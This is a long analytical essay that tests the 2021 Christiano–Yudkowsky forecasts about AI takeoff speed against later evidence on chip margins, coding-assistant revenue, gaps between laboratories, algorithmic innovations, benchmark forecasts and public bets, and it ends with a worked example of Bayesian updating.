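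Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that this sort of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. If so, AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky limits his claim to things people can test, which is more cautious than saying that Claude has reached the core of general intelligence. AI research is only partly testable, because a short experiment can show that a program runs faster but may not show whether a new idea will work in a system a thousand times larger.

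If the ability does carry over to AI research, both men expect very rapid progress, but they disagree about whether the economy will visibly change first. The world economy is still growing about 3% a year, which doesn't yet count against either of them, because Christiano had allowed plenty of time for a proof before growth reached 7%.

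## Tests of competitive advantage in chips, coding assistants and leads between laboratories

Chips and coding assistants are better tests of Christiano's claim that profit attracts rivals who soon close any lead than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is. Companies earn enormous sums from chips and coding assistants, while a proof earns almost no money. The disagreement is over whether heavy investment closes every valuable lead, or whether one group can know something valuable that its better-funded rivals have missed.

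### Secrets and crowded industries

The day after his first argument with Christiano, Yudkowsky restated the disagreement using an idea from the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel calls something a secret if people could discover it but few have. He thinks innovation slowed partly because people stopped believing in secrets and so stopped looking for them.

In his log with Christiano, Yudkowsky objects that *Takeoff Speeds* describes a world without secrets. In that world, everyone who matters knows which research leads to powerful AI and how profitable it will be, so nobody could spend $1 billion on the key path before someone else had spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky had once invented such a world for his fiction. Vaccine factories there are ready when a pandemic begins, because investors have already worked out what they would be worth, whereas Earth had nothing like that when Covid arrived.

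He accepted that AI might turn out to resemble chipmaking, where progress is the sum of many small improvements and everyone knows the direction. But he said that even in chipmaking, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for much of the industry, had an advantage its rivals didn't share, as Intel had before it.

In his later conversation with Yudkowsky, Christiano acknowledged that a group can make giant improvements if its effort is large compared with all previous work on the problem. A small group can also get lucky, but this becomes less likely as the field grows.

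That left open when the competition should start to have an effect. Christiano said that none of the AI laboratories was close to covering its costs in 2021, so the stakes had been too low for companies to have tried every important application. Yudkowsky regretted this, because his own model allowed for the world to end while the laboratories were still losing money.

Christiano also noted that Yudkowsky could be right if there is a hidden method that makes AI far more intelligent, or a hidden application that earns very large profits. Revenue mostly tests for the application. Testing for the method requires measuring how long rivals take to match each other's systems.

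### Nvidia's markup

Nvidia designs the graphics processors (GPUs) that train and run most AI systems. In September 2021 Paul Christiano believed it sold them for ten times what they cost. Yudkowsky asked how Nvidia sustained that markup, since it sounded like "a pretty un-Paul-ish state of affairs". Christiano answered that the lead had never been worth much, because Nvidia hadn't sold many GPUs, especially outside gaming, and a rival would have had to spend a lot on research for a small return.

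He predicted that buyers would eventually move away from GPUs, that Nvidia could not maintain its markup, and that its shares would fall relative to those of other companies exposed to AI. He had already bet his own money on this over the previous year, when he mostly moved his Nvidia holding into other semiconductor companies. Those companies rose 50% while Nvidia rose 70%. He said this result made him like the bet more for the following year.

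A company's gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of what it sold. If the margin is *m*, prices are 1/(1 − *m*) times costs, so a tenfold markup would mean a margin of 90%.

| Period | Nvidia's gross margin | Price divided by cost |
|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2022 | 64.9% | 2.8 |
| Year to January 2023 | 56.9% | 2.3 |
| Year to January 2024 | 72.7% | 3.7 |
| Year to January 2025 | 75.0% | 4.0 |
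| Quarter to October 2025 | 73.4% | 3.8 |
| Quarter to October 2026 | 74.8% | 4.0 |

These figures cover the whole company, including its gaming business, so they can't confirm the tenfold markup on AI chips. They do show that the overall markup rose, despite a fall in 2022. That fall happened mainly because Nvidia wrote off chips it couldn't sell, not because a rival had caught up.

In November 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice that of a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion. According to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026), the company expects its margin to fall to between 71% and 72% in the next quarter, which would still be well above its 2021 level.

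The share prices also went against Christiano. By the end of 2025 Nvidia's shares were worth roughly eight times their September 2021 price, and TSMC's about two and a half times. Both men had thought TSMC a poor comparison, since a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could ruin it and Christiano didn't consider it very exposed to AI, but the gap is too large for these objections to matter much. Christiano would still have won a twelve-month bet, because both shares fell heavily in the first year and Nvidia's fell a little further. Yudkowsky had asked what timespan he meant, but Christiano never gave one.

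Christiano might blame an auxiliary assumption of his forecast, that Google or a similar company would compete for Nvidia's customers. He thought Google's own AI chips, TPUs, were basically as good as GPUs. He admitted during the conversation that he had wrongly expected Google to compete more aggressively.

This excuse is weak, because Christiano knew about Google's reluctance before he made the forecast and should have allowed for it. More importantly, the assumption is hard to separate from the model, in which companies don't leave huge profits unclaimed for years. Nvidia's gross profit in the latest quarter was about $87 billion, at a margin of 74.8%, so he can no longer say that the potential profit is too small. If Google had a comparable chip and was slow to sell it, the model was wrong about how companies behave. If the chip wasn't comparable, Christiano was wrong about the technology.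 That is less damaging to the model, but rivals have still had five years to build a better chip.

Nvidia may have started to face competition. Anthropic agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million of Google's TPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) separates Nvidia's sales to the largest cloud companies, which are the customers best able to design their own chips, from its other data-centre sales. Sales to the largest cloud companies rose 71% in a year to $60.1 billion in the latest quarter, while sales to everyone else rose 195% to $47.5 billion. The largest cloud companies' share of the total therefore fell from 69% to 56%. They may be replacing some of Nvidia's chips with their own, or the smaller companies may just be growing faster from a lower base.

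The forecast failed, but it is less clear that this helped Yudkowsky's case. Christiano had invited him to make a counterprediction and said that without one he couldn't claim afterwards that reality had proved him right. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't have one. Nvidia's lead isn't a secret in Thiel's sense either, since its rivals have known for years how profitable it is. They have had trouble copying it, partly because so many programmers already use Nvidia's software, and perhaps increasingly because Nvidia reserves so much of its supply in advance. Tom's Hardware puts Nvidia's commitments to suppliers at $390 billion, up from $119 billion six months earlier.

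Nvidia is good evidence against the claim that large profits quickly destroy a lead, but weak evidence that someone can get far ahead by knowing something nobody else knows.

### Revenue from coding assistants

Christiano forecast that Codex's revenue would quickly reach some starting point below $10 million a year and then double annually. If it had started at $10 million in 2022, it would have reached $160 million in 2026.

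GitHub Copilot, which Microsoft originally built on Codex, went on general sale in June 2022 at $10 a month. Microsoft said more than 400,000 people subscribed in the first month, and by January 2024 Copilot had 1.3 million paying subscribers. Anthropic has published figures for Claude Code, its coding assistant, which went on general sale in May 2025. The table converts both companies' figures to yearly rates.

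| Date | Product | Revenue at a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | GitHub Copilot | About $48 million, less any free trials |
| January 2024 | GitHub Copilot | At least $156 million |
| September 2025 | Claude Code | Over $500 million |
| November 2025 | Claude Code | $1 billion |
| February 2026 | Claude Code | Over $2.5 billion |

OpenAI has reused the name Codex for a newer assistant, which it sells largely as part of ChatGPT subscriptions. Any revenue figure for the assistant therefore depends on how much of the subscription revenue one assigns to it.

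Christiano's numbers were much too low. Early in 2026 Claude Code alone was earning more than 15 times what his forecast implies for the whole year. His estimate for the start was closer, since Copilot was probably earning tens of millions a year soon after launch.

It is harder to say whether the path was smooth, because the two men never agreed on a measure. Yudkowsky suggested that Christiano should win if income rose along a smooth exponential curve, and that he himself should win if it looked "jumpier", but he didn't know how to quantify this. In a discussion of machine translation in the comments under the log, Christiano offered him a usable measure by guessing that most of the growth in revenue, counted in doublings, would come in years when revenue less than tripled.

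We can apply that rule to coding assistants. Between the first two rows of the table, revenue doubled about 1.7 times, growing 2.3-fold a year. Between January 2024 and February 2026 it doubled at least four more times, growing about 3.8-fold a year, even if we count only Claude Code at the end of that period. Most of the growth was therefore faster than the rule allows. But Christiano had given his guess about translation only a 60% chance of being right. If he would have given the same chance for coding, and the chance was 40% under a rival model, this result would favor the rival by 0.6 bits.

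Growth at that speed can happen without anyone having a secret. Christiano told Yudkowsky that he wouldn't be very surprised if a technology went from no profit to $1 billion a year after its developers had been spending $1 billion a year on it. He said the "crazy part" would be somebody spending $1 billion and then earning $100 billion a year. Anthropic had raised well over $10 billion by the time Claude Code reached its first billion in revenue, so this case is far from the one he called crazy. Anthropic also entered a market that Copilot had already opened, and Christiano had said that a new competitor can make large gains if it is improving faster than the others.

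Copilot's history supports his view of how long leads last. It had a head start and backing from Microsoft and OpenAI, yet within four years a newcomer was probably earning more. Under his model, roughly the same should have happened to Nvidia.

Yudkowsky declined to forecast Codex, though he deserves a little credit for adding that if he did bet on a big jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated product like Codex or an anime companion. He also warned that revenue can understate a product's value when several companies compete to sell it. Similarly, he thought adoption of translation might jump but doubted that anyone could keep rivals out and charge high prices. His expectations about competition there were close to Christiano's.

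### Spending on a single system

In the conversation with Cotra that Christiano and colleagues published, Yudkowsky said he would start to be surprised if, by the end, a general AI had attracted more investment than one of TSMC's chip factories, which cost tens of billions of dollars. He said that investment of $50 billion would be weak evidence for Christiano's model and $10 trillion would be much stronger evidence.

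Whether anyone has passed the first marker depends on which spending counts toward the $50 billion. Yudkowsky first applied the figure to "particular AGI megaprojects" and the next day to the amount invested in a model. Stargate, the data-centre venture that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025, was to cost $500 billion over four years. Companies have therefore committed to ten times the marker if such a venture counts as a project to build general AI, but none has announced spending close to $50 billion on the computing used to train one model.

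The second marker has the same problem. Christiano's $10 trillion was an estimate for the entire effort to build an AI that transforms the world, including chip factories, data centres and research, not for a single model. He gave it after reading Yudkowsky's figure, so the two numbers aren't independent. Before that, he had written down $100 billion for a model trained by Google, with much more spending across the industry.

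Nvidia's data-centre sales came to $107.6 billion in the latest quarter, an annual rate of about $430 billion. They would have to grow 23-fold to reach $10 trillion a year, which would take a little over four years at the latest growth rate of 110%. These figures cover one supplier's sales to all its customers, not anyone's spending on a single system. Christiano also expected the AI and computing industries to make up 10 to 20% of world output by the time AI takes over its own improvement. Nvidia's total revenue is now about 0.4% of world output.

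On the broad reading, the spending so far weakly favours Christiano. If passing $50 billion was one and a half times as likely on his model as on Yudkowsky's, it provides 0.6 bits of evidence, compared with the 4.3 bits that Yudkowsky assigned to $10 trillion.

The speed of the increase could support Yudkowsky's view. Christiano said he would move closer to that view if research spending leapt from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year. Such a leap would let someone make sudden progress just by outspending everything that came before, as DeepMind did in Go. Nvidia's sales have been doubling in a year, very fast for an industry of this size but well short of Christiano's example.

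### How far ahead the leading laboratories are

The best evidence of whether one laboratory knows how to make more intelligent AI than its rivals is how long the rivals take to catch up. Money can't show this. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Google and Anthropic took about a year to release systems that clearly matched it.

The next case is closer to a Thiel secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. This greatly improved its results in mathematics and coding. OpenAI didn't publish the details of the method, and it hid the system's full reasoning from users. Google was showing a similar system by December. In January 2025, about four months after o1's release, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released a system that performed about as well as o1 on many tests, and it explained the method it had used.

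The lead shrank as the field grew, as Christiano expected, though two cases are too few to establish a trend. In the 2025 Olympiad, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the same score in the same month, which also fits his expectation.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the best Chinese systems trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Many of the strongest open-weight systems, which anyone can download and run, come from the same Chinese laboratories, so new abilities have also become freely available within months of first appearing.

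A short lag doesn't prove that a follower could take the lead. A laboratory that studies each new release, or trains on its answers, could stay seven months behind indefinitely without being able to find the next idea itself. The lag would then measure how quickly secrets leak after a release, and would be weak evidence of how long a laboratory could keep a secret by releasing nothing.

Laboratories hold systems back. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before the public could use it, so a competitor that matched it a year after its release was about 19 months behind. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released, and so did its improved result of August 2026.

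Yudkowsky had predicted something like this. He expected the most advanced prototypes to be much more capable than anything on sale, because turning a prototype into a product takes so long. Christiano said he didn't really believe in the "weird powerful prototype". Strong unreleased systems are therefore some evidence for Yudkowsky's view, though today's come from leading laboratories rather than an obscure project. They also weaken one of Christiano's main sources of warning. If laboratories sell only their older systems, revenue will become a less and less reliable guide to what the newest ones can do.

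However, the gap between a company's private and public systems doesn't measure its lead over a rival. If two laboratories each keep a system private for six months, neither gains on the other. OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts of October 2026 suggest that Anthropic wasn't alone in having systems capable of new mathematics. To measure the lead, someone with access to both companies' private systems, perhaps an auditor, would have to compare them directly.

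The size of an advantage also depends on how fast the leader is improving, so competition could keep every lead down to six months and still leave one group with an enormous advantage. A laboratory six months ahead has 1.4 times its rival's ability if ability doubles once a year, but 64 times if it doubles every month. In the earlier example of takeoff, successive doublings take 12 months, then 6, then 3, and so on. Suppose a rival enters the same sequence six months late and learns nothing from the leader. When the leader completes its fifth doubling, the rival hasn't quite finished its second, and the leader is about nine times as capable.

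The same example suggests that Christiano's claim about competition would be wrong where it matters most if an audit found that a laboratory had a two-year lead over competitors with similar budgets, in work that all of them were trying to do. The whole sequence takes 24 months, so a laboratory that entered it two years ahead would finish by the time its nearest rival began.

Short leads can't settle the dispute in Christiano's favor, because Yudkowsky's model also allows rivals to stay close together until one of them crosses the threshold. If Yudkowsky gave a two-year lead a 20% chance of appearing by 2030 and Christiano gave it 5%, finding one would provide two bits of evidence for Yudkowsky's model, while its absence would provide only a quarter of a bit for Christiano's.

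## Tests of scaling by trend forecasts and by the size of single innovations

How quickly a rival can catch up depends partly on whether progress comes from computing power (compute), which anyone with enough money can buy, or from new ideas, which a rival has to copy or rediscover. In September 2021 Christiano estimated how much compute a single new idea should be worth, and researchers have since measured this for quite a few ideas.

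### What a scaling law predicts

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. It is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, averaged over many tokens, so lower is better. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that the loss falls along a smooth curve as developers use more compute. A common version of this scaling law is

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* × *C*⁻ᵇ

where *C* is the compute and *E* is the loss that remains however much compute a developer uses, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers find *E*, *A* and *b* by fitting the curve to systems they have trained. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured a *b* of 0.093 for transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3 and most language models since. With that value, ten times the compute removes 19% of the loss above *E*, and removing half of it takes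 about 1,700 times the compute.

The law does not predict which abilities will appear or what anyone would pay for them. Suppose a system has to get all 20 steps of a task right. It succeeds 12% of the time at 90% reliability per step and 82% at 99%, so a modest improvement in each step can look like a new ability.

All the models are consistent with the same curve. Christiano expected to know roughly how much better a system gets when it is ten times larger, and he expected most progress to come from scaling and many small improvements. Yudkowsky thought that each technique eventually stops improving and needs a replacement. He expected trends that span several techniques to break upward occasionally, when somebody invents something as good as the transformer. He thought general intelligence would take at least one more big insight, maybe two to four. A sceptic like Marcus thinks the curve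 measures word prediction and shows steeply diminishing returns even there.

A curve that continues is therefore weak evidence about who is right, but the size of the individual ideas behind it could be stronger evidence.

### The factor-of-four claim

Christiano said he would be surprised if "a clever innovation does more good than spending 4x more compute". He added that the size of jump needed to surprise him was shrinking, so within a few years he would find even a factor of four very surprising.

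Yudkowsky thought he was extremely likely to win on those terms, and asked whether the transformer would have counted when it came out in 2017. Christiano guessed it wouldn't have, then checked the original paper and found a gain of about 100 times for English-German translation and 10 times for English-French. He accepted this as evidence against his model but did not expect more wins that big. Yudkowsky did, and they agreed they had found a real disagreement.

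Yudkowsky also advised Christiano to have someone check such a surprising number. After the log appeared, a reader recalculated the gain from the paper's results and got answers ranging from no gain to more than 300 times, depending on the method, so Christiano may have conceded too much.

The two men then tried to agree on what would count. Christiano wanted a comparison with the best methods of the time, not those of two years earlier. He would be most surprised if a new method matched an old result with a tenth of the training compute. The idea also had to come from little work compared with what people had already put into the problem. He guessed that the biggest gains in machine translation were already less than tenfold and falling, and that they would be less than twofold for work that could transform the world.

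In December 2021 DeepMind reported matching GPT-3 with less than a tenth of the training compute, using a system that looked up passages in a huge database. A reader asked whether this broke the rule. It probably didn't, because GPT-3 was 18 months old by then and the database supplied some of the information that a model otherwise has to learn in training.

### How much single innovations have been worth

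Gundlach and colleagues came closest to testing the claim directly. They took a small transformer, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The separate gains, including the switch to transformers, multiply to 21.7 times, but the improvements together gave a gain of only 7.9 times.

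In a comparison with LSTMs, an older type of network, at several scales, however, the transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew, so its advantage grew too. If the old method's removable loss falls as *C* to the power −*a* and the new method's as *C* to the power −*b*, the new method reduces the compute needed by a factor proportional to *C* to the power (1 − *a*/*b*). With invented values of 0.07 for *a* and 0.10 for *b*, that factor doubles each time compute grows tenfold. An innovation that reduced the compute needed by a factor of 2 when first tested would reduce it by a factor of 4 at ten times the scale and 16 at a thousand times.

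A test of Christiano's claim on such an idea therefore has no single result. Gundlach and colleagues put the transformer's advantage at about 77 times at 2017 compute levels and 352 times at 2023 levels. Yudkowsky anticipated this problem in 2021. He suggested that the first demonstration of a big win might work only slightly better than existing methods, and that the method might be 4 or 10 times as efficient a couple of years later. He also foresaw that Christiano might credit that gain to the small improvements people had added in the meantime.

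Measured efficiency gains depend as much on the baseline as on scale. A mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token, is more efficient than an ordinary transformer by a constant factor of about two. When Gundlach and colleagues compared a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models with LSTMs, efficiency appeared to grow by 63% a year, although the design never changed.

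Other gains shrink with scale. Wen and Hall (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network during training. Their inventors had claimed that some made training 1.4 to 2 times as fast. The best were about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned standard optimizer on small networks, but only 1.1 times as fast on networks with 1.2 billion parameters.

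For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and a colleague trained small systems with the public methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Six years of changes to the networks and their training multiplied efficiency by 3.7, less than Christiano's limit for a single idea. Better text multiplied it by 12. Using both multiplied it by about 15, or 1.57 per year. Patel and his colleague think this undervalues work on the networks, much of which made it possible to use large amounts of compute at all.

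Most of these results fit Christiano's view, but Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gains they could account for (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes. One was the transformer, and the other came in 2022, when DeepMind showed that developers had been making their networks too large for the amount of text they used. This roughly matches Yudkowsky's description of a few big ideas and many tiny ones. However, the 2022 change came from one of the largest laboratories, and its estimated gain was 3.7 times, just under the limit.

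The estimate for the transformer is also fragile. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) points out that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated results from tiny systems across five orders of magnitude of compute.

Another reader had argued that the transformer was exactly the kind of innovation Christiano ruled out, because it gave scalable methods to a field whose methods had stopped scaling. Christiano replied that this would cause an abrupt takeoff only if researchers had far more compute than their methods could use, for example if methods stopped improving at 10²⁵ operations when people could afford 10³⁰. He expected people in a crowded field to have already adapted their methods to the compute they had.

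### Why the yearly rate doesn't settle it

People often cite the overall rate of progress instead, meaning how much less compute it takes each year to reach the same ability. Estimates of this rate vary enormously. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two very different estimates, depending on whether it counts gains that require large scale. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a far higher one, based on the system that reached each level of ability with the least compute.

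| What the estimate covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|
| Improvements that work equally well at any scale, 2012–2023 | 1.09 times |
| Public methods and text in small systems, 2019–2025 | 1.57 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues' total, compared with LSTMs | 2.1 times |
| Statistical estimate from 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times |
| Epoch AI's best guess, including training after the first stage | 10 times (2 to 50) |
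| Cheapest system to reach a fixed ability | 60 times |

Part of the difference comes from systems that learn from the outputs of larger ones. Learning this way makes them cheap to train, but someone had to pay for the larger system first.

Even the highest rate wouldn't refute Christiano, because it doesn't measure the size of the individual steps. Twenty successive improvements of 12% each produce nearly the same total gain as a single tenfold improvement.

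Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, separated the contributions of scale, shared progress and individual companies in 809 language models. Compute accounted for 80 to 90% of the performance of the best systems. The best system at the end of their data used almost 5,000 times as much compute as the best at the start, while shared progress was worth a 7.5-fold increase. This supports Christiano's view of the frontier, and suggests that companies' secret techniques mattered less there than their spending. The pattern was different for smaller systems, where one company could train two models whose efficiency differed by a factor of 40. The data end in March 2025, too early to say much about the most important new idea since the transformer.

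### Reasoning training

That idea was the reasoning training behind OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates that GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed about 9 times as much compute to match o1 on a set of PhD-level science questions. Estimates for other tests and companies ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning training probably increased compute use by less than 20%.

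On the plainest reading, Christiano was wrong. Ten is well above his threshold of four, and it came three years after his statement, when the threshold was supposed to have fallen and the field had become very crowded.

He has two reasonable defences. First, OpenAI was one of the largest efforts in the field, so this was not obviously a small amount of work. Second, about half of the gain came from letting the system think for longer, which uses more compute each time someone runs it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, wrote 10 to 20 times as much text with extended thinking. If training and longer thinking contributed equally to a tenfold gain, each contributed a gain of about 3.2 times, again just short of four.

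The second defence is a little too convenient, because the training is what made the longer thinking useful. But the gain was uneven. About a tenth of the tests Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and the largest gains came in subjects such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Someone who cared mainly about creative writing might not have noticed a jump.

Reasoning training is probably the best evidence for Yudkowsky's expectation of more big wins. It is only moderate evidence for a threshold, because competitors copied the idea within months and the systems that used it kept improving incrementally.

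### Forecasts for 2025

Trend forecasts test whether AI is progressing as fast as expected, whatever the cause. In late 2024 the AI Digest, a website about AI, asked people to predict several measures for the end of 2025, and 421 answered. Epoch AI and the organisers later published the scores.

| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
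| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, computer-security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench, AI research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The benchmark forecasts were good, although the FrontierMath one is less impressive than it looks. OpenAI's o3 raised the score to 24% soon after the survey began, so people who answered later had a much easier question. The revenue forecast was far too low, partly because the starting figure was out of date.

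In the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected them later. The survey was therefore a good test of forecasting skill but a poor test of the models behind the forecasts. Someone might expect human-level machines to arrive late because they think progress on benchmarks will be slow, or because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to useful work, and only the first belief would lead them to forecast low scores.

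### Forecasts for 2026

METR defines an AI system's time horizon as the time a skilled person needs to complete software tasks at which the system succeeds 50% of the time. The horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 40 minutes for o1. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that it doubled every 196 days over the whole record (a factor of 3.6 a year), but every 131 days from 2023 onwards (a factor of almost 7 a year). *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that the faster pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reasoning training took up a large share of compute and developers could no longer expand it so quickly.

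In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. The record was then just under 5 hours. Seven weeks later she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. If the horizon had kept doubling every 131 days, it would have reached nearly 70 hours by December.

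That estimate of 12 hours had a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explained that the system had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving too few failures to show where its limit was. He concluded that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still said that measurement was getting harder.

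The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks, showed less change. It had been rising by 15.5 points a year, and Cotra predicted that it would go from 154 to 169 during 2026. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September, close to the old trend. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the speed-up that METR reported at Anthropic in November shows up mostly in unreleased systems. From public systems alone, one could argue that progress stepped up once in the spring and that its rate has not changed since. Someone who saw only the public record could therefore mistake an acceleration for a single jump, or miss it.

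Cotra also listed ten tasks for 2026. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five easier ones and 20% for each of five harder ones, so she expected about five successes. When she checked in mid-August, AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved every problem at that summer's Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably also made a passable visual novel. It could not organise a wedding or write a first-rate text adventure. She was unsure whether it could write a paper for a top mathematics journal, because it had proved new results but still explained them badly.

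She judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had expected. Three or four out of ten had succeeded with over a third of the year left, which is only slightly ahead of her forecast. Most of the surprise came from mathematics.

Cotra had made different errors in the AI Digest survey for 2025. She overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3 sharply raised the top score about a week after she answered. But she underestimated the three companies' combined revenue, expecting about $17 billion, little more than half the actual figure.

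Benchmarks can overstate what AI can do, though. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than METR's trend implies. The length of the tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's trend had suggested. Real work is messier than a test with a definite answer. Yudkowsky had expected scores to diverge from real ability in this way, and the gap also supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that high scores are little evidence of whether AI can do a job.

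### The sceptics' bets

In December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. They listed ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight. Marcus will then give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

Seven of the tasks are things that skilled people do routinely or could learn:

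- follow the plot of a new film
- answer questions about a new novel
- write accurate short biographies
- learn a new video game within hours
- write sound legal briefs
- produce 10,000 lines of code without bugs
- turn published proofs into a form a computer can check

The other three are a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, and a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human help. Brundage loses if AI fails at more than two tasks, so he needs it to achieve at least one of these three even if it manages everything else.

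The bet is still open, with almost 13 months left. Marcus could fairly object to counting the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as the discovery, because Alpöge chose the approach and guided much of the work.

The stakes are very weak evidence of what Marcus believes. Brundage breaks even if AI has a 91% chance of success, so the bet is worth taking for Marcus even if he thinks the chance is 90%. A win for Marcus would count against near-certainty about rapid progress, but it would not show that progress had stalled.

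Marcus was bolder in 2022, when he offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AI would not manage three of five tasks by 2029. The tasks involved films, novels, code, proofs and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Musk never accepted. In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on one of his exams, the economist Bryan Caplan bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett that no AI would earn an A on five of six exams by 2029. GPT-4 got an A within three months.

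### What fast progress can separate

Suppose, with invented figures, that the gradualist view gave an 80% chance to benchmarks staying on or above trend from 2021 to 2026, the threshold view gave 70%, and a forecast that language models would soon stall gave 15%. That outcome then provides 2.4 bits of evidence for the gradualist view over the stall forecast and 2.2 bits for the threshold view over the same forecast, but only 0.2 bits for the gradualist view over the threshold view.

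Christiano gains a small advantage because Yudkowsky accepted in 2021 that a run of announcements in which companies spent 100 times more and got much better results would be "perfectly on track" for Christiano's model. Yudkowsky's own model allowed for that outcome, but he also gave some probability to brilliant new techniques. The result does not count against Kapoor and Narayanan, since they never predicted a stall.

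The evidence about innovations matters more for what happens once AI does the research. Economists describe the returns to research by a number *r*, where doubling all the research ever done multiplies efficiency by 2 to the power *r*. If *r* is above 1, AI that improves its own software could cause a software explosion without any more compute. Epoch AI notes that existing estimates lie on both sides of 1. Faster measured progress raises these estimates, but if much of that progress came from running old ideas at larger scale, research contributed less to it and *r* is lower. After writing the review, Anson Ho considered a software explosion less likely than before, but still possible.

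A slowdown in spending would be a better test than another year of rising scores. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), compute in the largest training runs is growing about fivefold a year, which would mean 3,000 times more by 2030. Christiano thought announcements of 100 times more compute would have to stop once they cost $10 billion each. If efficiency gains then shrink as compute growth slows, as Gundlach and colleagues think they might, most of the progress came from scale. If new ideas keep producing large gains on a fixed budget, the evidence would favor Yudkowsky's account.

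*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found ideas that work best at large scale because they expected more compute every year. With a fixed compute budget, they might look for and find different ideas, so a few disappointing years after a slowdown in compute growth would not show that such ideas don't exist.

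## How to update when the models disagree about what the evidence means

If compute stops growing and AI progress slows, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Marcus will probably each explain the slowdown differently. Someone who isn't committed to any of their models still has to decide whether to worry more or less. Probability theory limits how she can change her mind, but it doesn't determine which model is right.

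### Expected updates must cancel

Let *U* be a catastrophe and *E* an event that may happen first. If her probabilities are consistent, then

P(*U*) = P(*E*) × P(*U* given *E*) + P(not *E*) × P(*U* given not *E*)

Her estimate today is therefore the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. She can be sure her estimate will change, but she can't expect it to rise on average. If she expects next year's news to make her more worried on average, she should be more worried already.

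The rule also works for someone who finds several models partly convincing and divides her belief among them. In this example, the first two probabilities of the event are the ones Yudkowsky and Christiano gave to Olympiad gold, and the other numbers are invented.

| | Threshold | Gradualist | Slow-change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her belief in the model now | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Probability of the event under the model | 16% | 8% | 2% |
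| Risk of catastrophe under the model | 60% | 20% | 1% |
| Her belief in the model if the event happens | 52.2% | 43.5% | 4.3% |
| Her belief in the model if it doesn't | 27.8% | 50.7% | 21.6% |

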